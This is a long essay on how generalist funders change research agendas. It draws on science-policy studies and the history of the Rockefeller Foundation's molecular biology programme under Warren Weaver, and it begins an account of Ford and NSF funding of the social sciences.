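# How large generalist funders change a research agenda: historical cases and AI alignment

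## What a generalist funder is and how money changes research

A research agenda is the set of questions a field works on and the methods it uses to answer them. Agendas change for reasons internal to a field, such as a surprising result or a better instrument, and also when the field's sources of money change. Most researchers need someone else to pay for their time and equipment, and funders usually have views on how both should be used. Their influence is easiest to see when a funder with interests in many fields, such as a large foundation, a government agency or a newly wealthy donor, starts paying for research in a small one. The best-known case is the Rockefeller Foundation's support, beginning in the 1930s, for what became molecular biology. A current case is AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend.

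*Governing Science* (Gläser and Laudel, 2016) reviews the literature on how science policy shapes the content of research. It found that scholars had closely studied how proposals are selected but had seldom followed the research itself. So more is known about how a funder can change a field than about how much the field changes.

### Breadth and shared premises

A generalist funder, like the US National Science Foundation, supports many fields and must justify its choices to people outside those fields, such as legislators or trustees. A specialist funder supports only one field, and its decision-makers come from that field or share its premises. A fund that logicians set up to pay for work in logic would be an example.

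Each definition combines two properties that can vary separately, how many fields the funder supports and whether the people who judge the work share the field's premises. Independent Research Fund Denmark (DFF) supports many fields and has specialist judges. Politicians choose the themes for part of its money, including green research, psychiatry and the Arctic, and expert committees then award the grants (DFF, 2025). Conversely, a charity for a single rare disease may have a board of patients' relatives and business people, none of whom has worked in a laboratory.

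The range of fields a funder supports determines what each field competes with for money. At a broad foundation, a grant for logic is money that could have gone to malaria or oceanography. The judges' assumptions determine which work in logic counts as good.

Reviewers from inside a field have biases too. Gläser and Laudel cite one study that found "cognitive cronyism" among reviewers, a leaning towards their own scientific outlook, and another that found interdisciplinary panels "deferring to expertise", leaving the decision to whichever member knows the applicant's field. A broad funder whose panels defer in this way picks individual grants much as a specialist funder would. A broad funder can also end up relying on reviewers who know the field less well. Müller (2026) describes this in *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge*, drawing on almost four decades of applying for and judging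 research grants, mostly in Europe. Müller reports that in specialised fields the best-qualified reviewers have often worked with the applicants, so strict conflict-of-interest rules exclude them, and their replacements rely on surface signals such as the prestige of the partners. This is one practitioner's testimony, but the mechanism is plausible, and its effect should be strongest in small fields where most researchers know each other.

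Some foundations use no panel and let a programme officer, the employee who finds, judges and manages grants in an area, decide what to fund. At these foundations, a single appointment can determine whether the person judging a field's proposals shares its premises.

### Five channels of influence

A funder influences research most directly by choosing among proposals. Critics have long complained that peer review selects "excellent mediocrity", meaning competent, mainstream, low-risk work, although Gläser and Laudel also found that programmes designed to select exceptional research can do so. Selection also affects which proposals get written, because researchers who expect a panel to prefer safe or applied topics plan such topics from the start. According to Müller, the problem arises because a panel must decide before the knowledge exists, so an applicant who admits that the outcome is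 unknown tends to score worse than one with a detailed work plan.

Money can also draw established researchers to a new topic. A European Commission (2024) report refers to the "directional adjustment costs" of such a move. Ordinary grants can even keep researchers on their current topics, because reviewers favour applicants with a record in the subject. Gläser and Laudel describe researchers who "bootleg" money from existing grants to start something new. Programmes that aim to recruit newcomers seem to do better. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, an economics working paper, found the largest shift towards a grant's topic under ARPA-E, a US energy agency that aims to bring in such newcomers.

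Money changes research more slowly through training. Doctoral students learn the methods of the group that has a place for them, and may keep using those methods long after the grant ends. How much of the funder's way of working they adopt depends on the field. *Why Funding?*, the introduction to a 2018 collection of studies, describes Marc Torka's comparison of doctoral programmes funded by project grants. In the social sciences, students' own research took on the form of a project. Physicists and astronomers ignored or adapted that form because long collective experiments, or in theoretical physics the student's own creativity, already determined how the work had to proceed.

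When a funder changes access to instruments, materials or data, it also affects researchers who never apply to it. Patent holders at first tightly controlled the use of certain genetically engineered mice. After the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated easier access, follow-on research grew and became more varied, according to a study by Murray and colleagues that Gläser and Laudel discuss. Restrictions can have the opposite effect, at least for a while. In 2001 the Bush administration limited federal money for human embryonic stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed. American research with such cells declined until 2003, then recovered between 2004 and 2007 through elite universities with other sources of money and through collaboration abroad.

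The remaining channel is the rules of evaluation, which set what an application must contain, what a grantee must report, and which results count as success. One such rule, set in France by legislators rather than a funder, required scientists who wanted to work with human embryonic stem cells to show that the research was likely to bring significant therapeutic advances. Brunet and Dubois, whose study Gläser and Laudel discuss alongside the American one, concluded that the requirement pushed French groups towards particular diseases and applied questions and away from fundamental research. It also left the groups scattered, with little collaboration between them.

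### Legibility and the demand for numbers

Rules of this kind matter most when the evaluator cannot follow the work without help. Legibility is how easily an outsider can see what a project is, whether it is going well and what it achieved. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott used the word for what governments need in order to tax and administer a society they do not know from the inside.

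Scott's opening example is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials wanted to know how much timber a forest would yield, and therefore how much revenue. On one sample plot, assistants walked abreast with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and tagged every tree they passed. They worked out the number of trees of each size from the nails left over. Foresters later drew up tables for a standard tree, then remade the forests to fit the tables by clearing the underbrush and planting a single species in straight rows. The first crop, which could take eighty years to mature, grew very well. The damage appeared only in the second, as soils thinned and pests spread. A forester whom Scott quotes put the loss of production at 20 to 30% within two or three generations of pure spruce.

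In research, too, a measure built to describe work can end up reorganising it, and early success may be a poor guide to the eventual harm. The parallel is limited, because Scott attributes the worst disasters of planning to authoritarian states acting on people who could not resist, and a foundation has no such power. Researchers can turn down its money or look elsewhere, as the American stem-cell laboratories did. The comparison is closer when a field has only one large funder.

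Legibility also depends on the audience. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for Cato Unbound, Scott contrasts local names, which serve people who already know the place, with official names, which guide a "stranger" through many places. Similarly, a small field that is clear to its members can be hard for a trustee to understand.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian of science Theodore Porter argues that experts rely more on numbers when they must answer to distrustful outsiders, whereas the usual explanation is that they want to resemble physicists. He restated the case in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) with the example of the US Army Corps of Engineers. A 1936 law allowed the Corps to build flood-control works only if the benefits exceeded the costs. Its calculations were loose at first because the congressmen overseeing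 them wanted projects for their districts. Then railways and electricity companies began attacking the figures in hearings, and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, fought the Corps over a dam in California using a different method that gave a contradictory answer. Those fights led to uniform rules and brought in academic economists to apply them; without that pressure, the engineers would have gone on using their judgement.

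Porter extends the argument to whole disciplines and their epistemic norms, meaning a field's shared standards for what counts as a good question, good evidence and a qualified judge. Tacit judgement works well in close-knit groups, but disciplines that are weak or politically exposed write their standards down. Psychology adopted statistical significance tests partly through parapsychology, whose claims were so suspect that it needed all the objectivity it could show. A field that comes to depend on a generalist funder becomes more exposed, because its new patron is an outsider who must satisfy other outsiders. On Porter's account, we would expect such a field to adopt more explicit milestones and more measurement. Whether that would do harm is a separate question. Porter grants that psychologists and sociologists also had good scientific reasons for adopting statistics, and adds that they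 sometimes narrowed their subject matter to fit the methods.

### Relabelling

Researchers can often change how they describe their work without changing the work itself. Gläser and Laudel report plenty of this "window dressing", along with "umbrella terms" vague enough to group unrelated projects under one promising name. *Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (Laudel, 2023) lists adapting the content of research as only one of four kinds of response to funding. Others include trying to change the resource environment and finding better ways to acquire or use money.

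The label on research funding can differ from the work it supports, even across a whole country. Leydesdorff and Gauthier compared national priority programmes in Canada and the Netherlands and concluded that Canadian researchers had used the programmes as an alternative source of funds, largely to continue existing lines of work, while Dutch researchers had expanded in the chosen directions. This was partly because the Dutch had lump-sum money to spare and the Canadians did not.

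In March 2025, the NIH told staff to have language about diversity, equity and inclusion removed from awards that did not support such activities. Because the NIH classifies its spending by running software over the text of awards, these edits changed which projects it counted in a category, even though the projects kept their funding. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) traced population names through 37,790 continuing awards. Among projects in the category for racial and ethnic minority health, 99.4% stayed in it if their summaries were unchanged, compared with 15.7% if the new summary dropped every mention of a racial or ethnic group. The edits may have been more than relabelling. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had lost the name and found that 49 had recast their aims concerning the population, but the edited text cannot show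 whether the research changed too.

### Growth, share and displacement

Even when researchers label their work honestly, the same figures can be read as growth or as sharp decline. If a field has 60 theorists and 40 experimenters, and a funder adds 180 experimental posts and 20 theoretical ones, the number of theorists rises from 60 to 80, but their share of the field falls from 60% to about 27%.

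| | Theorists | Experimenters | Theory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the funder | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After, if nobody switches | 80 | 220 | 27% |
| After, if 30 of the original theorists switch | 50 | 250 | 17% |

In the middle row, theory gains 20 people but loses more than half its share. Only the bottom row shows displacement, an absolute fall in work on one approach because money draws people to another. Here, that happens when more than 20 theorists switch, because there are 20 new theory posts. Relabelling can distort the count. If the 30 theorists only describe their work as experimental, a survey of job titles will count 50 theorists when there are 80.

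A fall in theory's share may still make its next grants harder to win. *Why Funding?* points out that peer review gives a field's own members authority over its money, and in the middle row nearly three in four potential reviewers are experimenters. Displacement is also more likely when researchers have no other funding. Laudel and Weyer, studying the Netherlands after the spare money had gone, found that state priorities could make fields outside them disappear.

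### Telling the funder's effect from the trend

None of these numbers measures the funder's effect. Funders often pick fields that are already growing, because these are easier to notice and to defend to a board. If the experimenters in the example would have reached 160 with other people's money, the funder's arrival accounts for only 60 of the 220, although it funds 180 posts. Counting funded posts can also understate the funder's effect if its entry leads others to add money to the same area, which economists call crowding in.

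Gläser and Laudel show how easily people can mistake a sequence of events for cause and effect. From 1989 Spain raised the salaries of academics who published enough in international journals, and publications rose. One team credited the scheme, but another later found a similar rise among researchers it did not cover. Norway introduced a publication indicator in 2004, but the main increase in articles in one large international database had started earlier.

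Comparing applicants with non-applicants runs into a related problem. Mancuso and Broström (2026) found that applicants to targeted calls moved towards the topic of the call more than non-applicants did, but that rejected applicants moved about as fast as funded ones. Writing the proposal may have been enough to change their direction, or they may have applied because they were already heading there. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have settled which. Topics also drift without targeted money, so *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, a 2025 conference paper, compares the rate of change under targeted programmes with the rate under ordinary grants. *Why Funding?* points out that most studies have looked at one scheme at a time, while researchers adapt to all their sources of money together. To credit or blame a single funder, one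 needs to know where the field was going before the money came and what similar researchers did without it.

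## Rockefeller and the making of molecular biology, 1933–1951

In 1933, the Rockefeller Foundation shifted its natural sciences division from general support of the physical sciences to "experimental biology", meaning the study of living things with the methods of physics and chemistry. Warren Weaver, the mathematician who ran the division, began calling the work "molecular biology" in 1938. By the mid-1960s, molecular biologists had worked out the structure of DNA and most of the genetic code, and many of them had received Rockefeller money. The programme has become a standard example of a funder creating a science, but historians have argued since 1982 over whether it did.

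### From buildings to a programme

Until then, the Rockefeller philanthropies had mostly paid for buildings and endowments. The historian Robert Kohler's *The Management of Science* (1976), based on the foundation's archives, puts their spending on the natural and medical sciences between 1913 and 1933 at $45 million, nearly all of it capital and most of it for a few institutions. One Rockefeller board gave $12.2 million to the natural sciences in the United States during the 1920s and earmarked 1.1% of it for research. This restraint was deliberate, because the foundation answered to no electorate and its trustees feared being accused of "dictating the course of scientific research". If it gave to a whole university, the university decided what to study. Committees of the National Research Council, a body of scientists, chose who received its fellowships.

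By the mid-1920s, American universities had outgrown the Rockefeller Foundation's fixed endowment, so capital grants no longer bought much influence. In 1928, Raymond Fosdick, John D. Rockefeller's chief counsel, merged several overlapping Rockefeller boards into one foundation with a division for each broad area of knowledge. The foundation's new aim was "the advancement of knowledge", which in practice meant university research. Its own officers would now choose what to support.

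The natural sciences division took about four years to settle on what it would support, and the choice depended heavily on who ran it. Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist who took over in 1930, proposed basic research useful to agriculture and forestry, but he resigned within a year. Max Mason, the foundation's president and a mathematical physicist, then recruited Weaver, his former student and co-author at the University of Wisconsin. Weaver told the trustees that the most striking progress in science would soon come in biology, according to *Warren Weaver* (1987), a memoir by the mathematician Mina Rees for the US National Academy of Sciences. Kohler regards the choice of field as historically contingent; under Spoehr, the division might have become known for its work on forests.

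### What the foundation gave up

Rees presents the new programme as Weaver's idea, which the trustees adopted. Kohler, working from the archives, gives Mason and the Depression a larger part. Weaver's first detailed plan, from the autumn of 1932, covered most of natural science. It included the physics and chemistry of "vital processes", the earth and atmosphere, genetics and quantitative psychology, with smaller sections on the structure of matter, colloid chemistry and probability. Mason struck out psychology and all the smaller sections. The trustees ended support for the earth sciences in 1934, after a few small grants.

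They had little choice but to economise. The yield on the foundation's securities had fallen from 6.59% of book value in 1929 to 4.21% in 1933, just as the cost of closing down the programmes of the 1920s was peaking. The trustees also abolished the "fluid" grants that universities had spent on research as they liked, stopped giving to scientifically weaker institutions, and trimmed the fellowships in mathematics, physical science and medicine. Kohler thinks the hard times helped Weaver by reducing a sprawling plan to a single theme, which grew fastest when money returned.

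These cuts came from one funder and are not evidence of displacement in the physical sciences. By 1932, quantum physics was already well established in American universities, and academic science had become a favourite cause of alumni donors.

Weaver's experimental biology programme spent far less in its founding years than its long-run average. He later put its total between 1932 and 1959 at roughly $90 million, or more than $3 million a year, but that includes a long period after the field was well established. The programme's first project grants, in 1933, came to $185,000. When Weaver arrived, the whole division had about $2 million a year, which Rees describes as a large share of all the money then available for research in the United States.

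### How Weaver worked

Weaver had no training in biology and began by teaching himself the subject. He had to judge proposals in eight disciplines, and at first he relied on outside advisers such as the National Research Council's committees. As he grew more confident, he looked for applicants himself. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* (Hans-Jörg Rheinberger, 2012) describes how two officers based in Paris, Wilbur Tisdale and Harry Miller, built up a network of researchers for him in Europe. The staff looked for people whose work already crossed disciplines and then, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, persuaded them to take on biological problems.

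Once they had found someone suitable, they mainly used project grants. These averaged about $6,700 a year, usually for three years, and each paid for a planned project in which physical scientists and biologists applied a physical technique to a biological problem. Weaver had first hoped to rely on grants to institutions, but the financial crisis ruled them out. Project grants turned out to suit both the trustees and Weaver. Kohler explains that they were large enough that the trustees didn't worry about scattering their money, and small enough not to look extravagant. The university paid the overheads. Weaver could choose each project to fit his plan, and could often discreetly influence its design. By the end of 1934, he had selected 39 projects, of which 16 were in biochemistry and biophysics, 10 in physiology and embryology, 7 in endocrinology and nutrition, and 6 in genetics.

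Such grants were also easy for trustees to understand. A trustee with a background in law or business could not judge an argument about protein chemistry, but could see that a physicist and a biologist were going to use a new instrument on an old problem for three years. Kohler adds that new physical techniques were almost certain to produce new and often striking results, which made them a safe choice for an officer who had to report progress.

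One early grant went to Harold Urey and a group of biologists and biochemists at Columbia University for experiments with heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Biochemists could build the heavy atoms into a fat, feed it to an animal and see where in its body they went. Another grant paid for Niels Bohr, George von Hevesy and August Krogh to do similar work with radioactive isotopes in Copenhagen. A third helped The Svedberg in Uppsala adapt the ultracentrifuge for biochemistry. The ultracentrifuge spins a solution so fast that large molecules settle out.

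Fellowships spread these techniques. Rheinberger points out that in the 1930s only a few places had each of the new instruments, and only the team that had built one knew how to run it. Researchers therefore had to travel to the instruments. A young European could spend a year in a leading laboratory at the foundation's expense and bring the method home. The foundation also helped scientists who left Germany after the Nazis came to power. One of its fellows, the Berlin physicist Max Delbrück, moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1937 and became a founder of the genetics of bacterial viruses.

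### Pauling, Astbury and Tiselius

Linus Pauling, a chemist at Caltech, had Rockefeller money before Weaver arrived. Mason had supported his X-ray crystallography, a method of working out how a crystal's atoms are arranged from the way they scatter X-rays. Pauling had made his name studying minerals and other fairly simple substances. Weaver made clear that the foundation was now more interested in the molecules of living things, and in the mid-1930s Pauling took up haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. In 1936, he and Charles Coryell reported that haemoglobin's magnetic properties change when it binds oxygen, a clue to the chemical bond between them. He then studied the shapes of proteins, and in 1951 he and two colleagues proposed the alpha helix, a coil that occurs in many of them.

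By then, Caltech was asking for much larger sums. The philosopher of science Vivette García Deister recounts in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (2011) that Pauling and the geneticist George Beadle sent the foundation a fifteen-year, $6 million plan in 1945 for work on the central problems of biology. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Confidential Monthly Report* (1949), a newsletter for its trustees, listed $1,240,865 in grants to Caltech. Pauling's career is good evidence that the money could redirect an established researcher, although he kept his methods and changed only what he applied them to.

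William Astbury, a physicist at the University of Leeds, needed less persuasion. He had already come to proteins through the textile industry, because wool is made of protein. He took X-ray photographs of wool fibres before and after stretching them, and the patterns differed, which suggested that the molecules were unfolding. Kohler reports that Weaver particularly favoured this work. Rockefeller support helped Astbury extend it to other biological molecules, including DNA. In 1938, he and Florence Bell, a researcher in his laboratory, published X-ray pictures of DNA. They correctly inferred that its flat units lie stacked about 3.4 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) apart, but got the rest of the structure wrong.

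The Swedish biochemist Arne Tiselius used electric fields to separate proteins in solution, which drift at different speeds because they carry different charges. In the early equipment, the boundaries between the proteins blurred. After a year at Princeton on a Rockefeller fellowship, Tiselius returned to Uppsala and built a much better apparatus with a grant from the foundation. In 1937, he used it to separate blood serum into albumin and three groups of globulins, a division doctors still use. Other laboratories then built or bought their own versions of the apparatus. Rockefeller money also paid for several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States.

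### The manager of science

Kohler is more concerned with the job Weaver made for himself, which he calls "manager of science", than with these discoveries. Unlike the director of a single laboratory, Weaver oversaw a large part of chemistry and biology across many universities in several countries. He set priorities, strengthened weak points and found people to do the work, but left the research itself to them. In today's terms, he was a programme officer with a plan for a whole area of science. Walter Fletcher was doing something similar at Britain's Medical Research Council.

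His reports from the later 1930s show how he ranked fields. The ideal field had some record of success and plenty of room to grow. Experimental embryology was healthy but not yet ready for his methods, so he let it stay small. Nutrition already had money from government and the pharmaceutical industry. He called biophysics "an orphan subject" because it had few secure jobs for young physicists, and building it up would have required professorships and laboratories that the foundation was unwilling to fund. Biochemistry, cell physiology and genetics had trained people, established problems and a good chance of early results, so they received most of the money. These criteria were reasonable, but they favoured fields that could produce results soon.

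Outside experts had raised objections in 1934, when the trustees commissioned a review. Simon Flexner, director of the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, warned that such a plan would tempt scientists to choose topics to win grants, and he thought it odd that physicists and mathematicians should dominate research in biology. Henry Dakin, a biochemist with a private laboratory, asked for less planning and "more scientific opportunism". Fosdick, who led the review, partly agreed. If a foundation announced an interest in some subject, he wrote, "there will be plenty of institutions that will develop a zeal" for it. He kept the programme but asked Weaver to be careful. David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School and a trustee, doubted that large sums would bring quick solutions but predicted, largely correctly, that slow work would prove profoundly important within a few decades.

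Kohler concludes that the role depended on Fosdick's protection and on the foundation's structure. The federal agencies that later took over science funding were much larger and used peer review, which left their officers less discretion. In *A Policy for the Advancement of Science* (1978), he argued that the Rockefeller programmes had nonetheless influenced how those agencies worked. The agencies seem to have found it easier to copy the project grant than to give their officers Weaver's freedom to choose.

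### Counting Nobel laureates

Accounts written for donors tend to give the foundation most of the credit. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits it with "almost singlehandedly rooting this new field of science". The usual evidence is a count of Nobel laureates. Eric Gilliam writes in his widely shared essay *A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation* (2023) that beneficiaries of the foundation won 15 of the 18 Nobel Prizes that went to molecular biology between 1954 and 1965.

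Rees traces the figure to Weaver's 1970 autobiography. Weaver wanted objective support for his belief that the programme had mattered, and he cited a list that Beadle had drawn up in the late 1960s. Beadle had identified 18 laureates from those years, counting people rather than prizes, who had been involved in some aspect of molecular biology, and 15 of them had received Rockefeller help. Beadle knew the field well, but he was hardly a neutral judge, since Weaver's division had paid for his early work and he had shared a Nobel Prize in 1958.

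Weaver thought that the timing mattered more than the total. The foundation had helped the 15, on average, more than nineteen years before their prizes, so most of the help must have come in the 1930s and 1940s. This is fair evidence that its officers and advisers were good at spotting talent, since they were not simply backing people already famous for their prize-winning work.

The count of laureates is much weaker evidence that their money made the difference. It leaves out everyone who received a grant and never won a prize, and it doesn't show how common Rockefeller support was among good researchers generally. CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations*, a history from a science-policy centre at Arizona State University, describes the foundation as the "Main Event" in basic biology until the war. If the foundation had supported 80% of the able researchers in these fields, about 14 of any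 18 laureates would have had its money even if the grants had changed nothing. The count also gives a one-year fellowship the same weight as a decade of support.

A letter that Delbrück sent Weaver in 1967 is more direct evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Without the foundation's encouragement in 1937 and its support until the mid-1940s, he wrote, "I would hardly have been able to make my contributions to biology". He was writing thirty years later to the man who had helped him, but the claim is specific, and it is plausible because he had left Germany and was changing fields.

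It is harder to judge whether biology as a whole would have taken the same course without the programme. Kohler finds nothing new in Weaver's basic idea. By the early 1930s, the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan and his school were predicting that the next great advance would be a chemical understanding of the gene. Embryologists were excited about chemical signals in the embryo, and physicists, including Bohr and Delbrück, expected a revolution in biology. But it is not clear who else would have paid for ultracentrifuges and for teams drawn from several departments in the middle of the Depression. The programme's most likely effect was that work many people already wanted to do began sooner and on a larger scale.

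### Abir-Am's critique and the replies

The historian Pnina Abir-Am went further in a 1982 article in *Social Studies of Science*. As García Deister summarises it, Abir-Am argued that the foundation's real policy was technology transfer. It picked scientists with administrative ability and paid them to apply the tools of physics to biological problems. Abir-Am called this the "colonisation" of biology by physics. She accepted that it accelerated the turn towards molecules, but argued that the foundation's contribution to the discipline was more apparent than real, because molecular biology became a discipline only in the 1960s, when governments were paying and power in science had shifted.

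Part of this dispute is over what counts as molecular biology. Rheinberger divides its history into periods, the first running from about 1930 to 1950, when researchers used new instruments to study proteins and genes. The structure of DNA, the genetic code and most of the textbook discoveries came in the next two decades. Historians who start the field in the 1930s therefore find Rockefeller money nearly everywhere, and much less government money than those who start with the double helix.

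Abir-Am also pointed to a proposal the foundation had declined to fund. In the mid-1930s, a group around the biochemist Joseph Needham, the embryologist Conrad Waddington and the philosopher Joseph Woodger wanted to set up an institute in Cambridge that would combine embryology with mathematics, physics and chemistry to study how organisms take shape. This seemed to be the kind of union between sciences that Weaver was asking for. For Abir-Am, the refusal showed that the foundation could recognise a physicist bringing an instrument to biology but not a project in which biologists and theorists set the questions.

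The foundation also had more ordinary reasons for caution. Kohler shows that it had stopped grants to institutions in the financial crisis and that its trustees discouraged large projects until late 1936. Weaver did support Dorothy Wrinch, a mathematician from the same circle, and in 1936 he listed her work among the best evidence of the programme's influence, though her theory of protein structure later proved wrong. The refusal shows that a new institute for theoretical biology was hard to sell to this funder, but not that Weaver rejected theory as such.

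Four historians replied in the same journal in 1984. John Fuerst argued that physics had not only given biology techniques but also defined which problems molecular biologists would study. Edward Yoxen doubted that technology transfer was central. He thought the foundation organised its grants around problems partly to change what counted as an explanation in biology. Robert Olby discussed Weaver's support for Astbury and Pauling, and Ditta Bartels discussed whether the policy had succeeded. Abir-Am answered that Fuerst and Yoxen had wrongly assumed that the foundation's grants were governed by its philosophy, which she described as a slightly old-fashioned positivism.

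The word "colonisation" describes some of the individual grants better than others. In the Netherlands, the physicist Leonard Ornstein and the microbiologist Albert Kluyver jointly led a Rockefeller-funded group that studied photosynthesis and other processes by measuring light precisely, and Kluyver was not the junior partner. At the University of Chicago, a similar spectroscopy project slowed down whenever the physical chemist in charge had no biologist to work with. Whatever Weaver intended, physicists needed a biologist's help to find something worth measuring.

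### A test on the operon

García Deister noticed that both sides took for granted that the foundation paid for work on the fundamental problems of life, as it and its advisers had defined them. Historians commonly listed gene regulation among those problems. She tested the assumption on a famous solution to one of them.

In 1961, François Jacob and Jacques Monod of the Pasteur Institute in Paris explained why the bacterium *Escherichia coli* makes lactose-digesting enzymes only when lactose, a sugar, is available. In their model, one gene produces a repressor, a molecule that attaches to a site called the operator and keeps the neighbouring enzyme genes switched off. Lactose disables the repressor, and the genes switch on. Jacob and Monod called a group of genes controlled by one operator an operon.

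Gene regulation was missing from the plans of the foundation's leading grantees, which suggests that the foundation was not paying to solve problems known in advance. García Deister reports that Pauling did not include it in his 1945 list of the great problems of biology, and Jacob and Monod did not start with it either. In the mid-1950s, Jacob was working in the institute's attic on viruses that lie dormant inside bacteria, while Monod was on the ground floor studying how bacteria begin to produce an enzyme. Gene regulation became a problem they could work on together only towards the end of the decade, when they realised that the two phenomena might have the same explanation. The foundation's contribution was apparatus and equipment for Monod's department. García Deister concludes that Abir-Am was right about technology transfer, and that historians should also stop describing molecular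 biology as the solution of problems fixed beforehand.

The operon is a single case from after the programme's main years, and the Pasteur Institute had other sources of money. The case also partly supports the foundation's defenders, because some of the people and tools that helped explain gene regulation had come through its programme, even though the foundation had not foreseen the question. García Deister notes that Jacob's experimental methods owed a good deal to the Californian researchers on bacterial viruses who had gathered around Delbrück, and that scientists studying regulation used the ultracentrifuge and electrophoresis.

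### Social control and the place of proteins

In *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), the historian Lily Kay argued that molecular biology came to dominate the life sciences because leading scientists and their sponsors steered biology towards a shared vision of science and society. In Kay's reading, that vision was one of social control, in which experts would understand and manage human behaviour. Weaver's own writing supports this reading. In a 1934 progress report, he asked whether genetics would let people "hope to breed, in the future, superior men", whether science could bring sex "under rational control", and whether enough knowledge of the body would make it possible "to rationalize human behavior". At the time, his division and the medical division presented their work to the trustees as one programme, with a large place for "psychobiology", the biological study of mind and behaviour.

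Kohler's earlier account gives reasons to doubt that this aim shaped the research for long. During the Depression, Weaver was addressing anxious trustees, one of whom wanted much of the foundation's money to go to the study of crime. Kohler thinks psychobiology gave a vulnerable programme "administrative shelter". After 1934, Weaver appealed less often to practical uses, and in 1937 Fosdick moved research on sex and hormones to the medical division, somewhat to Weaver's relief. Weaver thus gave up the work closest to social control. Kay's argument is stronger for the foundation as a whole, because the foundation kept funding that research under another director. Kohler himself traces Weaver's role to an ideal of a well-managed society.

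Researchers also need not share their sponsor's aims. A scientist could study the magnetism of haemoglobin without any interest in managing human behaviour. García Deister makes a related point about Paris, where she finds that changes in research followed local and often conflicting ways of working rather than one coherent vision.

Kay also charged that the programme had placed proteins at the centre of life at the expense of other molecules. The programme did emphasise proteins. García Deister quotes Weaver's view that they entered into almost all vital processes, and the X-ray, ultracentrifuge and electrophoresis grants all went largely to protein research. But most biochemists of the 1930s expected genes to be made of protein, so Weaver was following expert opinion more than overruling it. That opinion began to change in 1944, when Oswald Avery and his colleagues at the Rockefeller Institute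 found that DNA could carry a hereditary trait from one strain of bacteria to another. The methods that the protein programme had paid for proved useful for DNA too, as Astbury and Bell's photographs had already shown. The money probably reinforced a mistaken belief about genes for some years, but nobody has shown that it delayed the discovery of the double helix.

### Priorities and standards

The programme's better-documented effect was on priorities. The foundation stopped supporting some subjects and started supporting others, Pauling turned from minerals to haemoglobin, and physicists found they could make a living from biology. But in a 1936 report, Weaver wrote that a considerable part of the grants had increased the amount of research in the chosen fields without significantly changing its nature or quality. He thought the programme's main success lay in a smaller number of projects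 that would not otherwise have happened, and that even this success was "as yet potentially rather than actually" achieved.

The case for a change in epistemic norms rests mainly on biochemistry. Kohler found few biochemists in the usual academic sense among the people who received Weaver's biochemistry grants. The discipline's older American leaders were missing, and most of the money went to chemists, physicists, physiologists, mathematicians and biologists. By the late 1930s, a new generation of biochemists, many of them from the Rockefeller programme, knew how to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge. Their idea of a well-made experiment had changed as well. Kluyver told Tisdale that he had thought he knew something about accuracy until he saw how constantly Ornstein checked the strength of his light sources.

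The new standards that spread most clearly were practical ones about measurement, and they spread with the instruments. The new standards did not amount to a belief that physics could explain life. After leaving the programme, Weaver wrote to Francis Crick, one of the discoverers of the double helix, that he doubted the reductionism of modern physics suited the study of biology, according to the National Library of Medicine's online archive.

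These standards also outlasted the foundation's patronage. In 1951, as federal money was replacing the foundation's as the main support for this research, Weaver presented a plan to move his division's funds towards agriculture. Some biology grants continued for years, and the Dutch photosynthesis group kept its funding until 1957. Rheinberger dates the wide spread of the new instruments to the late 1950s, when a laboratory could use one without the people who had built it. By then, many governments and universities were paying for molecular work, so the later spread of these standards cannot be credited to Rockefeller alone. The foundation's influence is clearest in the 1930s, when the instruments were rare and it paid for both the machines and the people who learned to use them.

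## Ford, the National Science Foundation and the social sciences, 1945–1970

Warren Weaver's grants gave biologists new instruments, and their standards of measurement changed with them. After the Second World War, American social scientists had to satisfy patrons who mostly offered an idea of science modelled on physics. Over the next 25 years, much of sociology and political science turned towards measurement, general laws and value neutrality. Historians disagree about how much of that change the patrons caused.

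### Why social scientists courted the natural sciences

The political scientist Emily Hauptmann's *The Constitution of Behavioralism* (2009) reports that federal spending on social research fell much more steeply after the war than spending on the natural sciences. Social scientists also had a poor reputation in Washington. At a time of widespread hostility to socialism, critics called their work ideology "disguised as science", as the historian Mark Solovey puts it in the University of Toronto's *Hampered by 'scientism?'*.

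When Congress created the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950, the law did not name the social sciences, referring only to "other sciences". The physicist Harvey Brooks, who later sat on the NSF's board, recalled in the Social Science Research Council's *The Effect of Sponsorship upon Social Science Research* (1983) that many influential physical scientists feared a political backlash against social research that would hurt their own fields too. Social scientists therefore had to persuade politicians that they were not reformers, and physicists that they were scientists. They could address both concerns by claiming the same objectivity as physics. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC), which represented the disciplines and organised research across them, made this argument while lobbying for a place in the new agency.

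### Ford's Behavioral Sciences Program

The Ford Foundation offered large sums sooner than the NSF did. It was mostly a local charity in Detroit until the start of the 1950s, when it began giving nationally. Between 1951 and 1957 its Behavioral Sciences Program paid out about $24 million. The behavioural sciences received a small part of Ford's money, about $8 million of the $186 million it gave away from 1951 to 1954. But Ford was by far the recipients' largest private source of outside money.

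Ford chose the name "behavioural sciences" deliberately. Donald Marquis, a psychologist who helped design the programme, warned in 1950 that people associated "social science" with social reform and socialism. He wanted social scientists to be more like physicians, who diagnose a particular malfunction and have no scheme for rebuilding society. He later added that a new label "enabled us to define an area rather than accept already defined areas". *A "Not Particularly Felicitous" Phrase* (Pooley, 2016) attributes the label's quick spread to Ford's choice of name and to quantitative social scientists who were eager for Ford's money.

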